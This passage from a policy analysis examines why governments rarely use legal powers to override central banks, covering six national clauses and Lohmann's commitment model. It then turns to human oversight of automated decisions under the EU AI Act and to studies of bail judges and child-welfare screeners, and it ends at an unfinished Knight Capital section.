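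American history leaves little doubt that a government without an override will still try to influence the central bank, though it may not succeed. Johnson failed, while Nixon largely succeeded. The wartime cases are harder to judge because the Fed would probably have helped to finance a world war anyway.

Salib and Skinner are also right that informal influence is hard to check. In February 2019 Powell dined with Trump and the Treasury secretary, a few days after the Fed signalled a pause in raising interest rates. The Fed announced the dinner, but such announcements seldom include minutes of the conversation. The Fed also had legitimate reasons for the pause, including low inflation. Outsiders could not tell whether Trump's complaints had influenced the decision, as they could have if he had issued a formal direction.

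The strongest argument for a formal power is that it could end on a fixed date. Informal help in both world wars continued long after the fighting stopped because nobody had agreed when it would end. If Congress had allowed the Treasury to direct the Fed for three months at a time, with a vote on each renewal, Congress would surely have approved the ceiling on bond interest rates in 1942. By 1948 the Treasury would have had to explain every three months why a wartime measure was still necessary. Congress might have agreed, since cheap borrowing is popular, but the question would have come up without a public quarrel between the Fed and the President.

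The weakest claim is that a lawful route would reduce the use of unlawful or informal ones. Governments with an override also pressure their central banks informally. India's government sent letters that mentioned section 7 but never issued a direction. In Britain, Alistair Darling pressed Mervyn King to lend more in 2007, and in 2016 Mark Carney, then Governor, felt the need to say publicly that the Bank would not take political instruction. Salib and Skinner claim only that formal powers lessen the risk, because a governor under pressure can point to the proper procedure. That is plausible, but they do not compare how much pressure governments apply with and without an override. The Indian case suggests that a broad power can make informal demands more effective.

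Skinner later gave evidence that complicates the argument. In the Economic Affairs Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), she told the House of Lords that the Bank of England was "invariably operating in the shadow of the Treasury's statutory levers". She contrasted the Bank, whose yearly remit from the Treasury included climate change, with the Fed, which had been able to decline a role in climate policy by pointing to its narrow mandate. Besides the remit, her list of levers included the indemnity for bond purchases and the Treasury's role in financial crises, with the powers of direction in the background. Her evidence therefore counts mainly against the levers ministers use regularly. A narrow emergency power could exist without those levers, although it never has in Britain.

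The safeguards would also have to work in the United States. Salib and Skinner cite the view of Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, that an override should be transparent, open to legislative scrutiny, limited by clear criteria, and rarely used. They also expect courts to enforce the limits, and note that British judges have become more willing to question ministers' claims about the public interest. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court quashed a minister's attempt to keep Prince Charles's letters to government departments secret. But judges might well hesitate to decide whether a fall in share prices is an economic emergency. Scrutiny by Congress would also be weak if the president's party controlled both chambers, unless the law required some opposition votes to keep a direction in force.

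Opponents of overrides say the power does harm even when nobody uses it, because the inflation-bias argument applies as soon as wage-setters think a government might intervene. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) describes an ECB study that supports this view. The study used data from 155 countries over 50 years to compare conditions before and after reforms that strengthened central bank independence. Independence helped keep prices stable by making monetary policy more credible, and credible central banks may not need to raise rates as aggressively.

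The study is good evidence against letting ministers set interest rates, but weaker evidence against a narrow emergency power. The reforms it covers changed many things at once, and some of the resulting laws, including Britain's, kept an override. When Gordon Brown announced in May 1997 that the Bank would set interest rates, he wrote that the government would keep a power to give instructions in extreme circumstances. Long-term interest rates still fell sharply, because investors expected lower inflation. They were comparing the new system with one in which the Chancellor made every decision, so the fall does not prove that the emergency power did no harm. It does suggest that any harm was small compared with the benefit of independence.

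The same comparison looks worse for the United States, which already has an independent central bank. Britain's override came with a large transfer of power away from ministers, but an American one would give the executive a power over monetary policy that it has never lawfully had. Investors would probably ask why the government wanted it. Congress would be more likely to reassure them if it passed the law during a calm period and also defined "for cause," so that the president could lawfully overrule the Fed but could no longer punish its members for their votes.

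## Why governments almost never use these powers

Governments have formally used only one of the six override clauses in the table below, Japan's, and the Bank of Japan refused the request. The economist Susanne Lohmann showed how an override power could change interest rates without being used, because a central bank that fears an override gives way first. But governments also have easier ways to get the rate they want, and for long periods they agree with the bank. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations applies just from seeing that a power is unused.

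| Clause | Form | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Publicity | Role of the legislature | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, section 19 (1998) | Direction | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | The Treasury, after consulting the Governor | Three months at most | Order goes to Parliament after the Treasury makes it | Both Houses must approve within 28 days, not counting recesses | None |
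| Canada, section 14 (1967) | Directive | A disagreement that consultation has not settled | The finance minister, with cabinet's approval | The period stated in the directive | Canada Gazette at once, Parliament within 15 days | No vote | None |
| Australia, section 11 (1945, kept in 1959) | Dispute procedure that ends in an order | A disagreement about "the greatest advantage of the people" | The Governor-General, on the Treasurer's recommendation | No limit | Order and both sides' statements go to Parliament within 15 sitting days | No vote | None |
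| India, section 7 (1948) | Direction | The government thinks it necessary in the public interest | The central government, after consulting the Governor | No limit | None required | No vote | Consultations in 2018, no known direction |
| Japan, Article 19 (1997) | Request to postpone | None stated | The Bank's own Policy Board | Until the next monetary policy meeting | The Bank publishes a summary of the meeting | None | Request on 11 August 2000, refused |
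| New Zealand, section 12 (1989) | Temporary replacement of the objective | None stated | The Governor-General, on the minister's advice | 12 months for each order | New Zealand Gazette and Parliament | No vote | None by March 2012 |

Strict legal conditions do not explain why governments so rarely use these powers. Section 19, in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), requires an emergency and two parliamentary votes. Section 7, in Indian Kanoon's text, requires only a consultation and an opinion about the public interest. No government is known to have issued a direction under either section. The directive power in Justice Canada's text has no emergency test and has gone unused for nearly sixty years, and the Dutch finance minister's power went unused for fifty. If legal conditions were the main obstacle, governments should have used the looser clauses more often. The sample is small, with six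 clauses and a handful of serious disputes, but it suggests that the obstacles lie mostly outside the statutes.

### How an unused threat can change policy

Lohmann's 1992 paper *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* starts from Kenneth Rogoff's model of an inflation-averse central banker, who does too little to support output and jobs when a shock hits the economy. Lohmann adds a government that can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. In the model, everyone acts in a fixed order.

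1. The government appoints the central banker and fixes the override cost, for instance by writing an easy or a hard procedure into the law.
2. Workers and employers set wages, allowing for the inflation they expect.
3. A shock hits the economy, such as a sudden fall in productivity.
4. The central banker sees the shock and chooses a policy.
5. The government either accepts that policy or pays the override cost and imposes its own.

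At step 5 the government overrules the banker only if it would gain more than it lost by doing so, and the banker knows this at step 4. After an ordinary shock the gain would be too small, so the banker can ignore ministers. After an extreme shock, the banker's preferred policy would provoke an override, and ministers would then get everything they wanted. The banker does better by moving towards the government's position just far enough that an override is no longer worthwhile. The government therefore gets a more accommodating policy in a crisis and never has to use the power.

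The working-paper version describes the power as an option to dismiss the banker. The reasoning is the same, because it requires only that the government can get its way by accepting some loss.

The government must stand to lose enough by overriding the bank, because of what happens at step 2. In Barro and Gordon's formula, with the numbers used earlier (a = 1 and b = 4), the government always prefers inflation of 4% once workers have agreed their wages. If the bank delivers zero inflation, an override that raises it to 4% is worth 8 to the government. If the government would lose 8 or more by overriding, the bank can safely keep inflation at zero. If it would lose only 2, the bank has to allow inflation of 2%, the lowest rate at which an override would gain the government no more than 2. Wage-setters expect this and ask for 2% more, so the country has permanent inflation of 2% with no extra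 jobs. An override power that the government could use with too little loss therefore does harm every year, even if it is never used.

If the penalty for overriding the bank were prohibitive, the bank would have no reason to give way even in a disaster. Lohmann concludes that the best penalty is above zero but limited, high enough to remove the everyday temptation to override and low enough that a government would accept it in an extreme case.

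### A simplified example

This example covers only steps 4 and 5 and leaves out wages and shocks. The government wants an interest rate of 5% and the bank wants 8%. The government's loss is the square of the gap between the rate and 5, so a rate of 8% gives it a loss of 9. Overriding the bank brings the rate down to 5% but adds a loss of 4.

If the bank kept the rate at 8%, the government would override it, because an override would leave the government with a loss of 4 instead of 9. At 7% the government's loss is 4 either way, and the example assumes that a government with nothing to gain leaves the bank alone. So the bank sets 7%. The power to override has lowered the rate by one percentage point and cut the government's loss from 9 to 4, but the public has seen only a central bank announcing its decision.

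The bank sets the rate it prefers or (5 + √c)%, whichever is lower, where c is the government's loss from using the override. When c is 4, the bank can go as high as 7% without being overridden. If it had wanted 6.5%, it would have set 6.5%, and the override power would have made no difference.

| Actual override cost | Cost the bank expects | Rate the bank sets | What the government does | Final rate |
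|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | Accepts | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 7% | Accepts | 7% |
| 9 or more | 9 or more | 8% | Accepts | 8% |
| 4 | 9 | 8% | Overrides | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 6% | Accepts | 6% |

If a government can override the bank without any harm to itself, the bank has no independence. It might as well set 5%, because the government would overrule anything higher. If overriding would do the government too much harm for it ever to try, the bank can set whatever rate it likes and the clause has no effect. An observer would count no overrides in either case.

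The only override in the table results from a mistake. The bank thinks the harm to the government from an override would be 9, so it sets 8% and ends up with 5%, which is much worse for the bank than the 7% it could have had. In the last row, a timid bank makes the opposite mistake and gives up a point more than it had to, but outsiders never learn of it.

Overrides caused by mistakes should also be rare, because a bank that is unsure of the override cost has good reason to be careful. Suppose the bank's loss is the square of the gap between the rate and 8, and it does not know whether the override cost is 4 or 9. If it sets 7%, its loss is 1 in either case. If it sets 8%, it loses nothing if the cost is 9, but its loss is 9 if the cost is 4, because the government will then impose 5%. Setting 8% therefore gives the bank a lower expected loss only if the chance that the cost is 4 is below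 one in nine.

This assumes that a central bank cares only about the interest rate, but it may also want people to see that it is independent. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) cites recent work by Svec and Tortorice, who argue that households suspect political control when interest rates follow the government's demands too closely. A bank that fears this suspicion might hold out for 8% even if that risked an override.

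### Whether central banks give way in advance

India in 2018 comes closest to Lohmann's account. The government cited section 7 in its letters, the board of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) granted part of what the government wanted, and no known direction followed. The RBI was also in a weak position to refuse a direction, because under section 30 of the Act, as published by the RBI, the government could supersede the bank's Central Board if the bank failed in its legal duties. However, the government's appointees sat on that board, so the RBI might have made the same concessions without section 7.

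In August 2000, Japan's Policy Board rejected the government's request by eight votes to one. This also fits the model. Article 19 gave the Board the final decision, so it had no override to fear and no reason to concede.

A later Japanese episode is harder to interpret. In January 2007 many analysts expected the Bank of Japan to raise its rate from 0.25% to 0.5%, and some officials worried that this would hurt weak consumer spending. One minister said the government had not decided whether to ask for a delay. Then the finance minister, Koji Omi, said it would not ask, according to The Japan Times' *Central bank won't be asked to delay vote* (2007). The Board kept the rate unchanged that week and raised it in February, so the government got a delay without asking for one. The Board may have given way to ministers, or it may have wanted another month of figures. If it did give way, an override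 cannot have been the reason, since the government had no power to impose one.

In Britain in 2007, the prospect of an order from Alistair Darling did not make Mervyn King hurry to lend to the banks. Darling had to ask officials whether he could give such an order. The central bank in Lohmann's model adjusts its policy to avoid being overridden because it knows exactly what the government can do and how much the government would lose by doing it. A central bank cannot anticipate an override in this way when nobody is sure how far the government's power extends.

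In the Australian dispute of November 2026, the Reserve Bank raised its rate despite calls for an override. The dispute does not test Lohmann's model, because it was about a quarter of a percentage point, and the model predicts that a central bank will ignore the threat of an override when so little is at stake.

The cases therefore offer one plausible example of a bank giving way to a legal threat, and even that one has other explanations. Successful threats are hard to find, though, because neither side has a reason to disclose them. A governor who adjusted a decision to avoid an override would be unlikely to admit it, and a minister who got a lower rate without taking responsibility for it would prefer to keep quiet.

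### What investors would do

A government that overrode its central bank might face a falling currency and more expensive debt. Nobody has measured these effects for a formal override of interest rates, because none of these governments has carried one out. Economists have instead studied what happens when governments pressure a central bank or replace its governor.

In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues studied President Trump's tweets criticising the Federal Reserve. Each tweet has an exact time, so they could compare market prices just before and just after it, leaving little chance that other news had caused the change. After the tweets, investors expected lower interest rates from the Fed, share prices rose and long-term government bond yields fell. Investors seem to have thought the Fed might give in a little, and they did not punish the government for it. But this criticism was some way short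 of an override, because the Fed still set interest rates.

Bolhuis and colleagues, two economists at the International Monetary Fund and one at Stockholm University, studied a more forceful kind of interference, the politically motivated replacement of governors. They collected 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024, including those of all six countries in the table of clauses. They set aside changes that followed clear rules and showed no sign in the press of government displeasure or favouritism. For the rest, all three independently read the news reports to judge why the old governor had left or the new one had been chosen. They excluded departures caused by personal scandals and counted the remaining changes as politically motivated. One example is India in 2016, when Raghuram Rajan left after public attacks on him, although every governor in the previous two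 decades had received a two-year extension.

Governments that replace governors for political reasons often do so when inflation is already changing, so a before-and-after comparison would mislead. Bolhuis and colleagues compared countries that had just announced a political change of governor with countries that had not, and adjusted for existing trends in each economy. After a political change, short-term interest rates fell, actual and expected inflation rose, and the economy grew faster for a time.

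The effect on long-term inflation expectations depended on the new governor's views. The data were too sparse for the same method, so for each change of governor the study built an artificial comparison country out of several real ones. Expectations rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point within two years if the new governor held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to coordinate policy with the finance ministry, and did not move if the new governor was orthodox.

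A government can therefore appoint a respectable governor of its own choosing, get lower interest rates and faster growth for a while, and keep investors' long-term trust. It probably could not do as well with an override, because publicly rejecting the central bank's judgement and imposing a lower rate looks much more like appointing an unorthodox governor than a respectable one. In Viral Acharya's Argentine example, borrowing costs jumped after the government had both demanded the bank's reserves and forced out its head.

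These results are limited because deciding whether a change of governor was political takes judgement, and most advanced economies in the sample had no political changes. Much of the evidence comes from four emerging markets where at least three-quarters of the changes were political. Investors in Canada or Australia might forgive a single override that came with a good reason and an end date, or they might react worse because they had never expected one. A finance minister does not need an exact figure for the reaction, because the uncertainty is itself a reason not to be the first to try an override.

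### The governor's resignation

Canadians expect the governor of the Bank of Canada to resign in protest if the finance minister issues a directive to the bank. A resignation would turn a disagreement about interest rates into a crisis, which helps explain why no minister has issued a directive.

The threat of a governor's resignation explains much less elsewhere. In Britain and Australia, a committee or board of nine sets the interest rate, so an override would reject the majority's decision rather than one person's, and the governor might have been in the minority. An Australian governor can also object through the board's statement to Parliament. The Bank of Japan can refuse a government request to postpone a decision, so the request gives its Governor no reason to resign.

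The threat to resign also works only against a government that wants the governor to stay. Canada's government spent the summer of 1961 trying to get rid of James Coyne, and by late 2018 some Indian officials would have been glad to see Urjit Patel go. Ministers like these would welcome a resignation after an override. They would still worry about how investors would react, but they would have that worry whatever the governor did.

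### Taking the blame

An override makes a minister answerable for the interest rate, as section 11 expressly requires (Federal Register of Legislation). Matt Grudnoff of the Australia Institute considers this the clause's main virtue. He argues in his *Senate Economics Legislation Committee submission on Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms)* (2024) that it lets voters know whom to blame or praise for the result.

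Overriding the bank makes the government accountable for the result, which is good for voters but unattractive to ministers. Suppose a treasurer orders the bank to hold its interest rate at 4% instead of 5%. If inflation then rises, the government will get the blame, even if inflation would also have risen with a 5% rate. If the lower rate prevents a recession, few people will thank the treasurer, because they won't know that one was coming. A treasurer who does nothing can blame the bank for high mortgage payments, as Donald Fleming did in Canada before a change in the law removed that excuse.

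India's government could give the RBI a direction without publishing it, which should have been tempting if blame were the only obstacle. It does not appear to have done so. But the RBI's officials would have known about a secret direction, and in October 2018 the existence of the letters leaked within weeks. The columnist Bhattacharya pointed out in *Govt-RBI spat* that using section 7 would keep the RBI free of blame and make the government accountable for its influence on policy. A finance ministry that expects a leak has to plan for the blame whether or not the law requires publication.

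Fear of blame, unlike fear of markets, explains why ministers so often prefer to press the bank in private. Investors may worry as much about private pressure as about an open order if they hear of it. But if the pressure works and stays private, the decision still looks like the bank's own.

### Cheaper ways to get a lower rate

A government will not pay a high price for something it can get more cheaply, and most of these governments can.

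The inflation target is the clearest example of a policy that governments can change without using an override power. In New Zealand, ministers twice loosened the target by agreement and never needed an order under section 12. The British Treasury can loosen the target in the remit letter it must send every year under the *Bank of England Act 1998*. In Canada and India, the target comes up for renewal every five years.

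A new target suits a government that wants easier policy for years, but it does little for one that thinks next month's rate rise is a mistake. It may also alarm investors more than a single disputed decision would.

Influencing a central bank through appointments is slower but does not change its target. According to the Bank of England, the 1998 Act lets the Chancellor directly appoint four of the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee. The committee voted five to four in February 2026, so one member of the majority voting the other way would have changed the result. The following month, Japan's lower house approved two academics for the Bank of Japan's nine-member Policy Board. Jiji Press reports that both favour active public spending and easy money.

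This route can be slow in Australia. The Treasurer appoints six of the nine members of the Monetary Policy Board, for terms of up to five years, and can dismiss them for misbehaviour or incapacity but not for their votes. If those terms were evenly spaced, a seat would fall vacant about every ten months. To reverse the six-to-three vote of November 2026, a government would have had to replace two members of the majority, which could easily take most of two years. Under section 11, it could reverse the decision in days. Grudnoff similarly argues that changing the board is too slow for an economic crisis.

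Informal pressure is the fastest substitute and the hardest to observe. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, measured it using country reports from two research firms, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Business Monitor International. Because these reports appear regularly for each country, they are less likely than newspapers to focus on the most famous disputes. She recorded whether the reports mentioned political pressure on each of 118 central banks in every quarter from 2010 to 2018 and, if so, whether the bank was resisting or giving way.

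In an average year, about 10% of the banks, or roughly twelve, faced reported pressure, nearly always to loosen policy. Binder writes in a summary of an earlier version of the study that 39% of the banks had at least one report of pressure. In that version, the share under pressure in a single quarter averaged just over 5% and peaked at 14% in early 2019.

Binder found that central banks with strong legal independence faced this pressure about as often as others, except in poorer countries, where legal independence went with slightly less pressure. Inflation was higher where there was more pressure, though high inflation may also provoke quarrels between governments and central banks.

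The figures are probably too low, because an analyst in London can report a minister's angry speech but not a telephone call that both sides kept secret. The most successful pressure is probably the least likely to appear in a country report. In a later chapter, Binder (2024) notes more generally that actual independence is harder to observe than legal independence.

*Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* offers a theory of why such pressure works. It treats a dispute as a bargain between the government, the central bank and financial markets. A public fight is damaging for a government, but a populist one may be willing to accept the damage, and the bank will often make concessions to such a government even though the bank's legal status has not changed. Over 9,000 analysts' reports, classified by machine learning, show that public pressure is far more common under populist governments.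 The logic resembles Lohmann's, except that a government needs only a reputation for not minding a fight, rather than the legal power that the bank fears in her model.

If that is right, a government with such a reputation can do without an override. The American record supports this, since Richard Nixon had no legal power over interest rates but still got much of what he wanted from Arthur Burns. Of all the explanations, the availability of easier substitutes has the most direct evidence. It doesn't explain everything, because some substitutes take years. A government facing a ruinous interest rate in a crisis might find that pressure failed and a new target came too late.

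### Plain agreement

A finance minister and a central bank usually want roughly the same thing. In Binder's data, about nine central banks in ten face no reported pressure in an average year. Even if analysts missed half the cases, about four in five would have faced none.

Modern arrangements make agreement between governments and central banks more likely. A government that sets the inflation target itself, as Britain's does, can disagree with the bank only about how to reach it. Regular contact also settles some doubts before they grow. At the Bank of Japan's meeting in December 2022, the finance ministry's representative told the Board that the government understood why it was letting long-term rates rise. China Daily (2023) reports that the purpose was to make loose monetary policy more sustainable. The government might have reacted worse if it had learned of the decision from the newspapers.

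In some periods, governments and central banks also had little to disagree about. For example, exchange-rate policy tied Canadian interest rates to American ones in the late 1960s and Dutch rates to German ones from the early 1980s.

Agreement between governments and central banks accounts for the quiet years, but not for disputes like those in Tokyo in 2000 and New Delhi in 2018, when governments openly wanted different policies. It also partly overlaps with the other explanations. A government will tend to agree with a committee if it appointed most of the members, and a bank that has already moved towards the minister's view will look as if it had always shared it.

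### What non-use cannot show

Australia's reviewers treated the disuse of section 11 as a reason to repeal it, while former governor Bernie Fraser called the power an important "safety valve", as AAP's *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank reforms* (2024) reports. Sixty or eighty years without an override is not strong evidence for either side.

Sixty years without an override is only weak evidence that a power is redundant. Suppose a power is either redundant, meaning that nobody will ever use it, or effective, meaning that the bank gives way before the government uses it, except when the bank makes a mistake. If such mistakes lead to an override in one year out of a hundred, the chance of sixty years without one is 100% if the power is redundant and about 55% if it is effective. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now think it about 65% likely that the power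 is redundant. If mistakes were rarer still, the sixty years would be almost no evidence either way.

A power may also go unused because it is too damaging to use even in a disaster. Such a power neither restrains the bank nor helps the government, and it needs reform more than repeal. Or ministers may not use a power because they get what they want by other means, and would turn to it if they lost those means. Grudnoff warns of the reverse, that Australian governments would pack the board or pressure its members privately if they lost section 11. But section 11 does not prevent either now, so repeal might change less than he fears.

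The Australian review argued that the power was redundant and, according to The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure*, that keeping it would undermine the Reserve Bank's credibility. These arguments are hard to reconcile. Section 11 could affect investors' trust in the bank only if they thought a treasurer might use it, and in that case it was not redundant. The review could have argued that only a reckless government would use the power, so keeping it carried a risk and no benefit. That case for repeal is coherent, but it rests on a prediction about future governments that the absence of past overrides does little to support.

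Supporters of an override likewise cannot cite its long disuse as proof that it is harmless while also claiming that it restrains the bank. If it restrains the bank in extreme conditions, wage-setters and investors may also take that restraint into account, as they do at step 2 of Lohmann's model.

### What evidence would help

Researchers could compare a country before and after it adopts or repeals an override. Garriga's *Central Bank Independence in the World. A New Dataset* records reforms to central bank laws in many countries that earlier studies overlooked, including numerous reforms that reduced independence. But Garriga warns that the relationship between independence and inflation depends heavily on which countries are in the sample. Few reforms also change only the override. The Netherlands and Germany repealed theirs while preparing for the euro, and Britain created section 19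 in the same law that gave the Bank control of interest rates.

Australia's failed attempt to repeal section 11, its override power, might be a cleaner test of whether investors care about such powers. They learned in 2023 that section 11 was likely to go, and in August 2024 that it would probably stay in some form. If they cared, the gap between yields on ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds should have narrowed at the first announcement and widened at the second. The second would be the better test because the first came with many other recommendations, though the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, also offered the opposition other concessions at the time of the second.

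A second approach would compare governments that differ in how easily they can override the bank. A British government with a large majority can get an order approved by the Commons far more easily than a minority government can. If the threat of an override matters, the Bank should give way more to strong governments than to weak ones, but only when the economy is in serious trouble. That pattern would be hard to explain in any other way. In practice, it would be difficult to test for because governments seldom publish the interest rate they would prefer.

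Bolhuis and colleagues used individual forecasters' predictions to estimate how strongly they expected each governor to raise interest rates when inflation rose. The forecasters expected politically appointed governors to respond less. The same method could show whether forecasters changed their view of the RBI in October 2018, after the letters became public but before Patel resigned. The sample would cover only about six weeks, and the letters were mainly about credit and reserves, but a clear shift would still suggest that section 7 had an effect of its own.

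The most direct evidence would come from archives. Historians can read the Bank of Japan's full minutes for January 2007. If a member argued for waiting because ministers were unhappy, that would settle a question that no statistical test could. Finding no such remark would prove less, since people rarely say such things when minutes are being taken. Canada's papers may be the most interesting, because John Crow, a former governor of the Bank of Canada, has suggested that a government once considered issuing a directive. If cabinet records confirm it, the next question is whether the Bank knew, and what it did with interest rates afterwards.

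## What happens when people can override automated decisions

Governments overrule their central banks so rarely that nobody can measure whether they do it well. But officials overrule automated systems every day, and researchers have checked the results. In one American city, bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases, and 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion. Child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania did better, catching many of the errors a malfunctioning tool made. At the trading firm Knight Capital, employees took 45 minutes to stop faulty software, and the firm lost over $460 million.

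### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* says these include systems that decide who is entitled to public benefits. INNOQ's *Annex III*, a condensed version of the Act's list of high-risk uses, also mentions policing, migration and the courts. Nothing on the list concerns economic policy, so the oversight rules probably would not cover software that set an interest rate.

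Those rules are in Article 14. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
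- halt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The organisations that use these systems have duties too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". If they have reason to think a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions for use, they must suspend their use of it and tell the developer and the regulator.

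These duties do not bind anyone yet, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

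Article 14 sets out what overseers must be able to do, but it does not require anyone to show that overseers catch a system's mistakes. People who know about automation bias may still suffer from it.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight. He thinks these policies assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack.

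Twenty of these rules restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can get around such a rule by having a clerk approve whatever the machine proposes. The rule also changes nothing in courts and child-welfare offices, where a person usually already makes the final decision.

Another fourteen emphasise the official's discretion to disagree. Green argues that people use this discretion badly, both when they accept automated advice and when they reject it. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. American judges often reject an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, which has raised detention rates.

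The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They suggest that overseers should understand how the system works, avoid depending on it and have the authority to disagree with it. American judges have long had that authority, but Green finds little evidence that it has improved their decisions.

Overriding a system well is hard when the system is usually right. Suppose it makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 of them right. An official who overrides 18 at random will, on average, correct about two mistakes and create about sixteen. To break even, the official must correct as many mistakes as they create, which means finding nine of the system's ten mistakes. If the system gets 99 right, there is only one mistake to find, and anyone who overrides more than two decisions must do more harm than good. This assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, an assumption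 that matters a great deal for economic policy.

Green also argues that oversight rules make poor algorithms look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing because they remained free to decide how much weight to give it. The company behind COMPAS also encouraged staff to override the score where appropriate. When a score is wrong, the company and the agency that bought it can both blame an employee who could have overruled it. Green would prefer agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

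He accepts that oversight can work, and cites the Pennsylvania tool as an example. Two studies of real decisions help show when it succeeds.

### Bail judges who departed from the recommendation

American bail judges decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 such cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and recommended releasing everyone else.

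The 62 judges could override the algorithm's recommendations for any reason, and they did so for 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. The recommendations still affected their decisions, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

If a judge releases more defendants than the algorithm would, more of them will miss court or be arrested again, but that may reflect a more lenient view of bail rather than poor judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores and only 11 had missed court or been arrested again, the judge's worse result would come from choosing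 whom to release, not from being more lenient.

The judge will have jailed some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if freed. The study can estimate this because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. Lenient judges released many people whom stricter judges would have jailed, and the behaviour of those people shows roughly how the defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

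On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin to decide which recommendations to override. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

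The successful judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The successful judges were no more experienced, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

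The less successful judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. This did not measurably reduce misconduct among the people they released.

The results probably can't be explained by judges caring about more than missed hearings and new arrests. The law in this city told them to consider nothing else, and the results were similar for defendants of different races and ages and for more and less serious charges. A better reason for caution is that the judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. With more time, some of them might have used their discretion better.

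### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be in danger, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave its call workers a tool that used official records about the family to score each report from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that the child would be removed from home, it flagged the report as "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

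The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores. Database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so a parent's record could look clean when it was not. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this glitch as a natural experiment. For 11,802 reports on which workers had a real choice, they recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores displayed and the decisions workers made.

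The workers took the tool into account but also used their own judgment. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have earned the mandatory flag. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such reports. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When a case deserved the flag, they were just as likely to investigate it even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

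The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Below the top scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions. One possible reason is that a worker who misses a child in danger has much more to fear than one who orders an unnecessary visit.

"Mistake" here means that the displayed score differed from the one the tool should have produced, and most of the differences were small. The study cannot show directly that the correct score was right about the child, but there is some independent support for it. Among the visited families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

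De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success mainly to a second source of information. The workers had heard the call and could open the official records that the tool was misreading. They also knew how to read those records because they had done the job before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

These results are more consistent with the bail study than they seem. The bail algorithm was working properly, so a judge who overrode it was claiming to predict behaviour better than it did. A call worker only had to notice that a score didn't fit the family's file. People can help catch forecasts based on false data even if they are bad at improving on sound ones.

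Both tools produced simple scores. Newer AI systems can also write out reasons for their recommendations, but this may not make oversight easier. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing workers the tool's inputs might have exposed the glitch, but might also have persuaded them that they did not need to open the original records. They also cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

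### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

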